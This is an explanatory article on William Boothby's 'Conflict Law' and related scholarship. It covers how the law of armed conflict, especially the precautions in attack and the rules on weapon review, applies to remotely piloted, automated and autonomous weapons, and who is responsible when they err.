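# William H. Boothby's "Conflict Law" (2014) on new weapons technology and the law of armed conflict

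## What is "Conflict Law", and what law does it start from?

*Conflict Law* (2014), by William H. Boothby, is a book about the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, and the strain that new weapons, new kinds of participant and human rights law put on it. This law governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of whether the war itself is justified. The states that wrote it assumed that people would choose the targets. In the preface, dated October 2013, Boothby asks how law written "on the implicit premise of human decision-making" can cope with machines that make those decisions.

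Boothby spent about thirty years as a lawyer in the Royal Air Force and led the team of service lawyers that set up Britain's system for checking new weapons against the law. He retired in July 2011 as Deputy Director of Royal Air Force Legal Services, with the rank of air commodore. His biography in *Bill Boothby on his new book "AI Warfare and the Law"* (2025) also lists a doctorate from a German university. Before *Conflict Law*, he wrote the treatises *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009) and *The Law of Targeting* (2012). In *AI Warfare and the Law*, which the US Naval War College published in January 2025, he tries to work out what AI must be able to do before its military use can satisfy the law.

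That later volume is free to read. Springer, which distributes *Conflict Law*, sells the main text but provides the preface, the table of contents, and the chapters' abstracts and footnotes for free. The footnotes are useful because Boothby uses them to cite the treaty article for each basic rule and to say where he disagrees with other lawyers.

### Why "conflict" and not "armed conflict"

The law of armed conflict applies only where an armed conflict exists, and much modern violence does not qualify as one or is a borderline case. In the introduction to *Conflict Law*, Boothby (2014) observes that the old concepts of war and peace have given way to fast-changing situations that are hard to classify. He adds that the law is also liable to change, and so takes a broad notion of "conflict" as his subject. He takes his picture of future conflict from a 2010 British defence ministry study, which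 foresaw states, armed groups and individuals fighting in the same place at the same time, using both conventional and irregular means.

Boothby calls the resulting range of legal categories the legal spectrum of conflict. Wars between states are at one end, and the full body of rules applies to them under Article 2, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Next are conflicts between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Article 3, also common to the four Conventions, sets minimum rules for these conflicts but does not clearly define them, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)*. International courts have since developed a working test that requires a certain intensity of fighting and a certain degree of organisation in the group. Riots, isolated attacks and ordinary crime fall below that threshold,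 and domestic law and human rights law govern the use of force in those situations.

When a soldier may lawfully kill depends on how the situation is classified. In a war between states, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier on sight, even one who is asleep or walking away, unless that person has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. A soldier who helps the police at home does not have that right. Boothby's notes cite the English rule, in the Criminal Law Act 1967, that force must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits killing only where it is absolutely necessary. They also cite *McCann v. UK* (1995), in which British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire, but still found against Britain because the authorities had organised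 the operation badly.

A government that declares an armed conflict widens its own power to kill, which is the main reason to be suspicious of claims that the old categories have failed. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss specialist whom Boothby cites at some length, complains that people who call the law inadequate rarely offer concrete proposals, and often leave it unclear whether they think the rules don't apply or apply but work badly. Boothby sees "undoubted force" in a related argument that treating the "war on terror" as an armed conflict may deny victims the better protection of peacetime law, and may tempt a state to pick the rules it likes and ignore the rest.

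Some conflicts are still hard to classify. Bohrer, in *Divisions over Distinctions in Wartime International Law*, argues that cross-border fighting between a state and an armed group does not fit neatly into any recognised category. According to RULAC's guide *Contemporary challenges for classification*, some scholars would put such conflicts in a third category. Remotely piloted aircraft have made this problem routine, because a state can now strike a militant in a country with which it is not at war without sending any of its own people there.

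### The rules on attack

States make this law by signing treaties, which bind the states that join them, and by building up custom, the general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Custom binds nearly everyone. In *The Law of Armed Conflict (International Humanitarian Law)*, Turns writes that the law grew from custom, some of it very ancient, and that states have codified it intensively since the late nineteenth century. Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 for wars between states, is the most important treaty for attacks. Britain ratified it in 1998. The United States and Israel have not, so only the articles that restate custom bind them. In *The Law on the Conduct of Hostilities*, a separate summary of the same rules, Boothby works from the law as it applies to the United Kingdom and gives a British reading of the Protocol throughout.

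The detailed rules rest on four principles, which Boothby takes from the British military manual: military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. Necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, and humanity forbids causing more suffering than that requires. Distinction and proportionality have developed into specific rules that an attacker can violate. The notes to Boothby's *People and the Legal Spectrum of Conflict* (2014), the seventh chapter of the book, give these rules article by article.

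The principle of distinction, in article 48 of the Protocol, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff. To be a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school, normally a civilian object, may therefore become a military objective if troops move in. Boothby's example is a factory that supplies computers to military headquarters, and he thinks an enemy may attack it.

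Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks and describes three kinds. In the first, the attacker fires at no particular target, as when a gun crew shells a town at random. In the second, the attacker uses a weapon that can't be aimed at a particular target, such as a long-range rocket with crude guidance fired at a barracks in a city. In the third, the attacker uses a weapon whose effects can't be contained. The usual example is a contagious disease. The article also treats an attack as indiscriminate if it bombards a whole district as though the separate military objectives inside it were one.

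The same article sets out the rule of proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Almost anyone would consider it excessive to bring down an inhabited apartment block to kill one sniper, but destroying an ammunition depot would probably be proportionate even if it was expected to kill a night watchman. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a lawyer judges the attacker on what was reasonable to expect beforehand, without a formula for weighing lives against military advantage.

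Article 57, on precautions in attack, turns all this into steps. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from attacking if they expect the harm to be excessive. If it becomes apparent after launch that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. Civilians should get a warning where circumstances permit, and the attacker must choose between targets of similar military value by taking the one that endangers civilians less. For an attack on a bridge, for example, the planner checks that army convoys use it, picks a small guided bomb over a large unguided one, schedules the strike for night, when the road is empty, and calls the aircraft back if a bus appears. A person carries out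 nearly every one of these steps, which is the premise the preface refers to. Article 58 puts duties on the defender too, including keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas as far as feasible.

### Civilians who join in

Civilians are immune from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The meaning of "direct part" is one of the most bitterly disputed questions in the field. Boothby belonged to the group of experts that the International Committee of the Red Cross convened on the question, and he attended every meeting but the first. The Committee published its own guidance in 2009, and Boothby wrote one of the critiques that followed.

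Most lawyers think a worker in a munitions factory remains a protected civilian, because she makes arms for unspecified use at some later date, usually far from the fighting. Someone who assembles a roadside bomb may do much the same work, but the bomb is for a known operation, soon and nearby. The American scholar Michael Schmitt, whom Boothby quotes, thinks few states would hesitate to attack the bomb-maker. Decision-makers can lose protection too. Boothby suggests that political leaders who select targets in an air campaign may well be taking a direct part in hostilities, and refers to the presidents and prime ministers who involved themselves in targeting over Kosovo in 1999.

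Boothby also disagrees with the Red Cross about cases of doubt. Under article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance extends this presumption to cases where it is unclear whether a civilian is joining in the fighting, but Boothby finds no legal basis for the extension. His is a military lawyer's position, and it leaves civilians more exposed than the guidance does. He does not dispute that the attacker must still take precautions.

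Treaties contain far fewer rules for conflicts with armed groups. Additional Protocol II, also from 1977, forbids attacks on civilians in these conflicts, but rebels have no combatant's legal right to fight, and the state may try those it captures as criminals. Customary law fills many of the gaps, as do expert manuals, in which groups of specialists restate the law. A 2006 manual from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo uses the term "fighters" for both sides and includes civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Such manuals are not treaties, and Boothby devotes a chapter to how much weight they deserve.

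### Targeting law and weapons law

The rules described so far, on whom and what a force may attack and with what care, belong to targeting law. Weapons law governs the weapon itself, regardless of the target. A soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle breaks targeting law, though the rifle itself is lawful. A laser designed to blind people permanently is an unlawful weapon, even when used against an enemy soldier in an empty desert.

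Weapons law contains two general prohibitions. It forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, to protect combatants, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, to protect civilians. Particular treaties also ban or restrict specific devices, such as anti-personnel mines. The second prohibition is easy to apply too broadly. Lawfare's notice *"Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict," by William Boothby* (2015) credits Boothby's first treatise with carefully distinguishing weapons that are indiscriminate as such from those that are indiscriminate only in some surroundings, which the law forbids only there. Article 36 of the Protocol makes both bodies of law part of procurement by obliging a state to carry out a weapon review, a legal check of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal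 Review*, counts Article 36 among the few rules in the field that bind in peacetime as well as in war.

### The twelve chapters

The book is about 450 pages long. After the introduction, chapter 2 sets out the legal spectrum of conflict and chapter 3 discusses the expert manuals. Chapter 4, "Interacting technologies and legal challenge", matches the position of automation and autonomy in the introduction's list of topics. An automated weapon follows preset rules or target descriptions, while an autonomous weapon, in Boothby's use, makes its own attack decision. Chapter 5 covers weapons law and future conflict, and chapter 6 covers new thinking about how to fight.

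In chapter 7, Boothby returns to people. He discusses contractors' employees, mercenaries and civilians who help with cyber, remotely piloted or autonomous attacks, and asks whether the notion of direct participation still works for such methods. Chapter 8 covers detention, particularly the legal safeguards owed to internees. Chapter 9 compares the law of armed conflict with human rights law, and chapter 10 proposes a practical way to work with both. Chapter 11, "War in the spotlight", covers the media and legal scrutiny that armed forces now face. Chapter 12 brings the book's themes together.

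According to the publisher, Boothby explains the current law on each topic and then identifies exactly where the problem lies. The publisher also says the book "demonstrates the continuing relevance of established rules". So although the book is about strain on the law, Boothby on the whole defends the law as it stands.

### How reviewers received it

Emily Crawford reviewed the book in the *British Yearbook of International Law* in January 2015. In the publisher's extract that booksellers reprint, she calls it "a rigorous, scholarly analysis" and says it is accessible even to readers who do not follow the technical side of autonomous weapons or cyber warfare. She expects its issues to occupy lawyers for decades. She does not say in the extract whether Boothby is right, and a publisher is unlikely to include any reservations she had.

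Lawfare, an American website on national security law, briefly mentioned the book in its June 2015 notice of the 2009 treatise. Its review editor wrote that *Conflict Law* is not a treatise and that it follows up the earlier book's closing remarks on the outsize influence of campaign groups over weapons law, from the landmine ban to autonomous weapons. It is fair to say that the book is not a treatise, but the emphasis on campaign groups fits the contents poorly. Neither the twelve chapter titles nor the introduction's list of topics mentions them. Judging by the notes to chapter 7, the "emerging actors" of the subtitle seem to be contractors, hackers, mercenaries and part-time insurgents. The chapters on weapons law and on the media may well discuss campaigners, and the editor, who had promised *Conflict Law* a separate review, was perhaps describing the theme that interested him most.

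## Can remote and autonomous attacks obey the rules on targeting?

Boothby thinks attacks by aircraft that a person flies from a distance can obey the rules on targeting, and attacks by weapons that find their own targets sometimes can. *Conflict Law* discusses these technologies in its fourth chapter. He had already worked through the targeting rules in *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack* (2013), an article for the International Review of the Red Cross' issue *New technologies and warfare* (2012). The article covers remotely piloted aircraft, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks, all of which let the attacker stay far from the damage.

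Boothby is concerned with whether a remote attacker can learn enough to take the precautions in article 57, not with distance itself. Armies have always tried to hurt the enemy from out of reach, and some people have always disapproved. Boothby cites Idomeneus in the *Iliad*, who boasts that he does not fight his enemies from afar. The longbow, artillery and the bomber each increased the distance, but people could still identify who had ordered an attack and who had carried it out.

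### Who selects the target, and when

With a remotely piloted aircraft, the operator selects the target at the time of the attack, using the aircraft's sensors and other intelligence. Boothby therefore considers the operator's duties "just as exacting" as those of a pilot in a cockpit. Whether operating remotely makes those duties easier or harder depends on the facts. A pilot in the aircraft might see something that the camera misses, but enemy fire might also distract him.

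In February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada mistook Afghan civilians for insurgents during an American special forces operation in Oruzgan, and as many as 23 people died. A US military investigation harshly criticised the crew and the commanders on the ground. Boothby mentions the case at the start of his article, but argues that errors do not make a method of attack unlawful if forces can use it lawfully.

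The 2009 *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, an expert manual from a Harvard research programme, takes the same position. It treats armed unmanned aircraft as military aircraft that may carry out attacks, and its rule 39 applies the duty to take feasible precautions equally to unmanned operations. Boothby wrote a paper on unmanned aircraft for that project and also covered autonomous operation, having realised while writing that researchers were already working on it. He recalled in 2025 that his fellow experts received his presentation with "a modicum of bemusement".

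With an automated weapon, a person chooses the type of target and the search area before launch, and the weapon finds the particular object. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy NG, a munition that can fly for up to nine hours and attacks enemy radars that match its settings. An autonomous weapon, in Boothby's sense, makes the attack decision itself.

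The 2012 article has no separate category for automated weapons. Boothby's example of "autonomous" attack is software programmed to recognise a tank, an artillery piece or an armoured personnel carrier. Such software follows preset target descriptions, so it is closer to automation. He clarifies the two terms in *Autonomous Attack* (2015). The difference matters because his 2012 argument works best for automated weapons. If a planner knows that a weapon will attack only one kind of radar, they can estimate what the attack is worth and whom it may hurt. They have much less information for those estimates when the weapon chooses the target.

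### What "feasible" means

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify the target and to take all "feasible" precautions in choosing how to attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A commander may therefore consider the danger to his own troops or the urgency of the attack.

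Boothby holds that the full set of duties applies to autonomous attacks. A commander might argue that he didn't owe the precautions because they were impracticable with no human present when the weapon struck. Boothby rejects this argument because the commander could have attacked in another way that allowed the precautions.

The standard can also change with technology. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a Leiden dissertation, notes that better technology may expand what is practicable, and so what the law requires. He also worries about the opposite effect, because if opposing weapons react in microseconds, deliberation may no longer be practicable for commanders.

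The Protocol does not specify who must take the precautions. According to the British military manual, which Boothby cites, this depends on who has discretion over how the attack is carried out. That could be a commander-in-chief and his planning staff, or a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. When a weapon searches for targets by itself, the people who plan the mission have most of this discretion.

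### The duties of article 57, one by one

Planners can partly verify a target before launch by choosing a kind of object that civilians do not own. But the particular object only appears during the search, so an operator or the weapon's recognition software has to make the final check at the moment of attack. Boothby thinks software can satisfy the duty to verify if it distinguishes military from civilian objects adequately and the attacker is doing everything feasible.

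Planners make almost all the choices about means and methods before launch, including the warhead, the hour, the area and the length of the search. According to Saxon, American planners estimating harm to civilians ask whether they have positively identified the target, who and what else is within the weapon's reach, and whether a different weapon or method would reduce the damage. If not, they estimate how many civilians the attack will injure or kill, and ask whether that is excessive. A remote operator can still change the method late in the mission, for example by waiting, whereas an automated weapon uses what it carries in the way its planners set.

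The duty to refrain from an attack that would cause excessive harm is harder for a machine to meet, because it calls for a value judgement. Boothby is unsure whether technology can make such judgements, so he proposes that people make them in advance. Planners study pattern-of-life data, which show when people are usually in an area. They then estimate the harm from attacking the chosen class of target, with the weapons on board, at any time during the planned search. Deserts, remote steppe and remote seas suit this method best. A less remote area may also qualify if the data clearly show that civilians will stay away. If planners cannot make this estimate, as in a crowded city, launching the weapon breaches article 57.

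The duty to cancel or suspend an attack doesn't fit this solution, because it arises only when a problem becomes apparent after launch. An operator who is watching can hold fire, but a weapon that can neither detect people nor receive a recall order will carry on. This problem existed before autonomous weapons. Saxon recounts that President Clinton was aghast to learn that the cruise missiles his forces had fired at an Iraqi intelligence headquarters in Baghdad had no cameras and could not turn back.

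Under a literal reading of the duty to cancel, a force might benefit from using a blind weapon, because no reason to cancel would ever become apparent. Boothby's general position largely avoids this problem, because he thinks a method of warfare is probably unacceptable if it prevents the attacker from making the judgements that the law requires. Planners who give up the power to cancel therefore need good grounds for thinking that they won't need it.

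People are responsible for giving any warning before launch. Circumstances will seldom permit one when the target is a mobile radar, because its crew would drive it away.

The last duty is to choose, from several equivalent targets, the one whose attack would cause the least harm. If one of two radars is beside a village, an operator can compare them during the search. A weapon that attacks the first match it finds does not compare them, so its planners must draw the search area to exclude the radar beside the village.

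Boothby thinks the planners of a cyber attack also need to understand beforehand the links between their own computer and the target, how the cyber weapon behaves, what else depends on the target system, and which other networks the weapon may damage on the way. Learning all this in secret is difficult, but an attacker who skips the assessment of civilian harm in order to keep the operation secret is likely to breach article 57.

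### An illustration: two hours over a fixed area

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar and sends an aircraft to search a fixed area for two hours. A month of records shows no civilians there at that time of day. After forty minutes, three lorries full of families stop beside the track where the radar stands. If the radar had switched on after twenty minutes, any of the three kinds of weapon could have destroyed it lawfully.

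The operator of a remotely piloted aircraft sees the lorries on a screen. The radar is still a military objective, and the families' presence does not make it immune from attack. But the operator must now reassess whether the harm would be excessive. The operator can wait for the lorries to leave, use a smaller missile or call off the attack.

An automated weapon that homes in on the radar's signal does not detect the families, and will strike when the radar transmits. Whether the attack is lawful depends mainly on what the planners could reasonably expect at launch. If the records showed no sign of travellers, the planners did not break the law, although the families may die. If a market brings families down that track every Thursday, launching on a Thursday is unlawful from the start. The planners could also have reduced the risk by limiting the search to thirty minutes. If someone watching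 from another aircraft sees the lorries and can recall the weapon, the duty to cancel the attack applies as usual.

An autonomous weapon might detect the lorries and hold fire. To do this as article 57 describes, its software would have to assess whether the expected deaths were excessive compared with the value of the radar. A cruder rule, such as never firing when people are within 300 metres, would avoid that judgement but let many lawful targets escape. If the weapon could choose other targets, the planners would need an estimate of civilian harm for each.

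Another option, known as "man on the loop", is to have a person supervise the weapon and step in when necessary. Boothby (2018), in *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies*, warns that keeping people experienced enough to intervene meaningfully will be a challenge.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. According to *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), many targeting duties apply to each "attack", and people often assert that commanders must make a legal determination for every one. If the whole two-hour mission is one attack, the planners' estimate may cover it. If the attack begins only when the weapon engages the radar, someone must make a judgement after the lorries arrive, but nobody is there to do so if the weapon is unsupervised. Boothby leans towards the broader view for proportionality, relying on another British declaration of 1998, under which military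 advantage means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole.

### When the target is a person

A man who may be a fighter is harder to identify than a radar. A radar has a recognisable signal and no civilian would normally own one, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, an insurgent or a farmer guarding his goats. He may also surrender, or be too badly wounded to fight. A remote operator can watch him for an hour and still misjudge his status. An automated weapon has no reliable description to match him against unless he wears a uniform.

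In 2012 Boothby ruled out autonomous attacks on people "for the time being at least". He knew of no system in the field that could distinguish soldiers from civilians. A system that could would still have to make the judgements about civilian harm.

The first of these reasons is now weaker. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, writes that machines can already recognise enemy uniforms and the standard gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so a weapon needs to detect only that expression. For fighters without uniforms, Wood would have the weapon treat everyone as a civilian until they visibly join the fighting, for example by aiming a rifle at friendly troops. He admits that this would miss a lookout or someone who directs mortar fire by telephone. The rule is cautious and reasonable,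 but it depends on the weapon distinguishing an aimed rifle from a carried one. It also does not settle whether the deaths of bystanders would be excessive.

### Does the law require a human to judge?

Jensen, an American law professor, argues that article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it. He sees no breach if a weapon can do the analysis as well as a person. He adds that states have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on particular weapons, without agreeing that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets. He makes the broader case in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020).

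The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it argued that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements, and that any AI system must be designed and used so that they can. Disagreement among states is good evidence that they have not adopted a new rule, but it does not settle what the existing one means. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only have meant people, so Jensen's reading is possible but strained.

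Saxon makes the opposing case, starting from the fairly uncontroversial claim that respect for human dignity is the reason the law of armed conflict exists. He supports this claim with a 1998 judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

He then argues that the final decisions under article 57 are value judgements. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor found proportionality much easier to state than to apply, because it involves comparing unlike things, such as innocent lives and the capture of a military objective. Commanders have to rely on common sense and good faith. Jensen could accept all of this and still hope that a machine will one day make these judgements well.

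Saxon's argument depends mainly on his third premise, that reasoning about difficult values is central to being a person and that handing it to a machine damages human dignity. Improving the machine would not remove this objection. He accepts that autonomous weapons may sometimes do better than soldiers, since they have no fear for their own survival and can wait longer before firing.

The weakness in Saxon's argument is that article 57 does not mention dignity. He rejects Human Rights Watch's argument that these weapons should be banned partly because they cannot feel compassion. He replies that the law requires respect based on objective criteria, not compassion. Much the same reply could be made to his own premise. He also relies on the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies, but he concedes that these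 words do not usually make a weapon unlawful by themselves.

Saxon ends by responding to Boothby, who told a United Nations meeting in 2015 that planners may sometimes be able to determine that a weapon's attacks will comply with the rules in all foreseeable circumstances. Saxon objects that nobody can foresee every change in a battle, so the planner leaves many decisions to the software, intentionally or not. He concludes that machines should gather information and do the calculations while people make the final judgements, except for instinctive decisions in close combat.

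This reply is convincing for long searches in busy places, but Boothby also thinks that an attack is unlawful when planners cannot predict the harm. Saxon accepts Boothby's point that planning may be enough in a relatively depopulated area. In practice, then, they disagree mostly about a future machine that could weigh civilian harm reliably. Boothby leaves that possibility open, while Saxon would still want a person to decide. Saxon gives states a serious reason to adopt a rule requiring this, but he does not show that article 57 already contains one. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and challenges such human-centred objections, including the claims that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion.

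### Do the critics misread distinction?

Wood defends autonomous weapons on different grounds. Critics argue that these weapons break the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He replies that the principle regulates attacks and rarely makes a weapon itself unlawful. Most definitions of autonomous weapons also include systems that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and it is rarely hard to tell military from civilian objects when those systems are used.

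Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and, given these two options, must use it, since article 57 requires attackers to choose means that reduce civilian harm.

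The obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. It carries out a process that a person started, and that person attacked the command centre.

This is a good argument against treating every autonomous weapon as unlawful, but the example depends on the building being a military objective and the attacker knowing the drone's error rate. If the same drone patrols a street where fighters and civilians mix, there is no building to target, so each person it shoots is the object of the attack. An attacker who uses it there, knowing that it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles, has failed to verify the targets.

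Wood's answer is also hard to reconcile with Jensen's view that a weapon may one day carry out the article 57 analysis itself. If Wood is right that a weapon only executes a process, then the person who launches it must have made whatever judgments the law requires, which is close to Boothby's account of mission planning.

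## How is a new weapon judged, and who answers for its errors?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a new weapon before its forces use it. If the weapon later kills the wrong people, responsibility depends on what the people behind the attack intended, knew or neglected. Review and responsibility are hard to separate for autonomous weapons, because a lawyer who approves such a weapon is also approving the targeting decisions it will make in place of soldiers.

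The fifth chapter of *Conflict Law* covers weapons law. Boothby also wrote about weapon review and liability in a 2012 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, and returned to both in *AI Warfare and the Law* in 2025.

### What article 36 demands

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions.

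The treaty's drafters did not define its main terms. On the modern reading Buchan gives, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, a means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is the way a force uses either. He therefore thinks a state must review programs like Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which suggested people and buildings in Gaza as targets, even though human officers made the final decisions. Software that only maps the terrain needs no review. Boothby treats a cyber tool that will cause death, injury or damage as a means of warfare, so a state must review that too.

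A fairly light check is enough while a state is only studying an idea, but the review should become more thorough during development. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government says about the weapon. Article 36 does not specify who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would know enough about a complex AI system to review it.

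According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines the review with the precautions in attack. The paper suggests this could be a useful model for AI. It would bring the legal check closer to the facts of a particular attack, but also to the people who want the attack to go ahead.

### States outside the treaty

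More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, while denying that customary law requires it to. Israel, which has not joined either, calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not say that they are compulsory.

The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law did not include article 36. Stuart Casey-Maslen, writing in the same issue of the International Review of the Red Cross as Boothby, finds this surprising. Customary law forbids indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and he doesn't see how a state can obey those bans without first checking its weapons against them.

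Buchan reaches a similar conclusion from article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. He thinks this requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. This duty is narrower than the one in article 36, because it does not begin at the study stage and does not cover other law, such as human rights. His argument seems better, since it does not depend on showing that most states carry out reviews.

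Most countries apparently do not review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty are known to do so, and those that do generally keep the results secret. Yet according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), participants in the main international talks on autonomous weapons and military AI have consistently named legal reviews as an important safeguard. The symposium's contributors consider these reviews essential but insufficient.

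### The tests a reviewer applies

A reviewer first looks for a rule about the particular kind of weapon, then applies the general rules. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

Treaties ban some specific weapons, such as blinding lasers, which states outlawed in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle. No such treaty covers AI, as Boothby notes in the slides for a 2025 talk. An autonomous weapon therefore fails this test only if it carries something already illegal, such as a prohibited warhead.

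The rule against unnecessary suffering concerns a weapon's effects on the people it hits. Autonomy makes no difference to those effects, because a fragment causes the same wound whether a person or a machine chose the target. The rule can still require conditions on a weapon's approval. For example, Buchan says a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

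The Protocol also prohibits methods and means of warfare that will foreseeably cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Boothby does not think this rule has become customary law. If he is right, American reviewers need not apply it, because the United States, unlike Britain, is not a party to the Protocol. An autonomous aircraft with ordinary missiles is unlikely to cause such damage in any case.

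The last general test is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. For a rifle, the reviewer checks that the bullet goes where the soldier aims. An autonomous weapon's software also selects the target, so the reviewer has to test how well it distinguishes a tank from a tractor. But a weapon that can't distinguish targets reliably in a city may do so at sea. Few autonomous weapons are likely to be indiscriminate everywhere, so this test will seldom rule one out.

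The review of an autonomous weapon must also cover targeting law. Reviewers have usually left distinction, proportionality and precautions to commanders, who know the situation. That works if a person can apply the rules when the weapon is used. If planners cannot make the necessary judgements before launch, and the weapon cannot make them afterwards, nobody will apply the rules. In his 2025 slides, Boothby includes under weapons law the question of whether someone, such as the operator, can apply targeting law to the system.

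Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. Australia already approves weapons this way, as "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations. The checklist protects civilians only if it reaches the commander and the commander can follow it, which may not be possible if a storm arrives after the vehicle has set off.

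### Systems that keep learning

If a weapon's software continues to learn in service, its test results may soon be out of date, and the reviewer also has to consider behaviour the software has not yet learned. Testing has limits even for software that stays the same. The training data may be biased or may not cover the place where the weapon is used, and an enemy can alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

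Whether the state must review the system again depends on what counts as a "new" weapon. Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes new when it changes materially. A state therefore needs another review if it modifies software that defends its networks so that the software can pursue attackers into their networks, but not if it makes a drone lighter to save fuel. He concludes that article 36 does not require continuous review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, including in service, and some scholars also favour this. Britain says that any change in a system's use or capability will lead to a further review.

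Buchan's test works well for changes that engineers make on purpose, because somebody knows about them. But a learning system can change without anyone deciding to change it, so the state would have to keep measuring the system's performance to find out whether a change was material. That is much of what continuous review involves. A simpler solution is to switch off the learning before the weapon enters service and review each retrained version before releasing it, though the weapon would then adapt more slowly to an enemy's new tactics.

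Many AI systems are also "black boxes" whose behaviour their developers can't always explain. Buchan warns that such a system's good test results may be largely luck. Boothby (2026), in *AI, the Box, and the Black*, a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, asks whether test results are enough or whether an unexplainable system is legally unacceptable. He also asks whether the law can accept an attack process that nobody can reliably determine to be proportionate. His 2012 article suggests a fairly strict answer to the second question, since planners breach article 57 if they launch an attack when they cannot predict civilian harm with acceptable assurance.

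On the first, he distinguishes in his 2025 slides between showing that a system can perform as intended and showing that it will, and he calls for realistic testing. This is sensible, because armies use plenty of equipment whose workings their soldiers can't explain. But a test result is good evidence only about conditions like those in the test, and an explanation of how the system works helps a reviewer judge how far the result applies elsewhere. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer, Buchan would restrict the system to defence, to predictable surroundings or to direct human control. If that is still not enough, the state may not use it.

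### When an operator or commander commits a crime

Even a weapon that has passed its review may hit the wrong target. Boothby judges the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft as he would a pilot in the cockpit, by whether the decision to attack was reasonable given the information available at the time. If a system fault corrupted that information and caused the mistake, the operator is probably not responsible. Enemy interference also counts in the operator's favour.

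An unreasonable decision is not necessarily a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to intentionally launch one knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. But Boothby points out that "there is no war crime of failing to take precautions in attack". Someone who carelessly sets a weapon's recognition software so that it targets civilians may face military discipline or lose their job, but they are probably not a war criminal, as they would be if they had done it deliberately.

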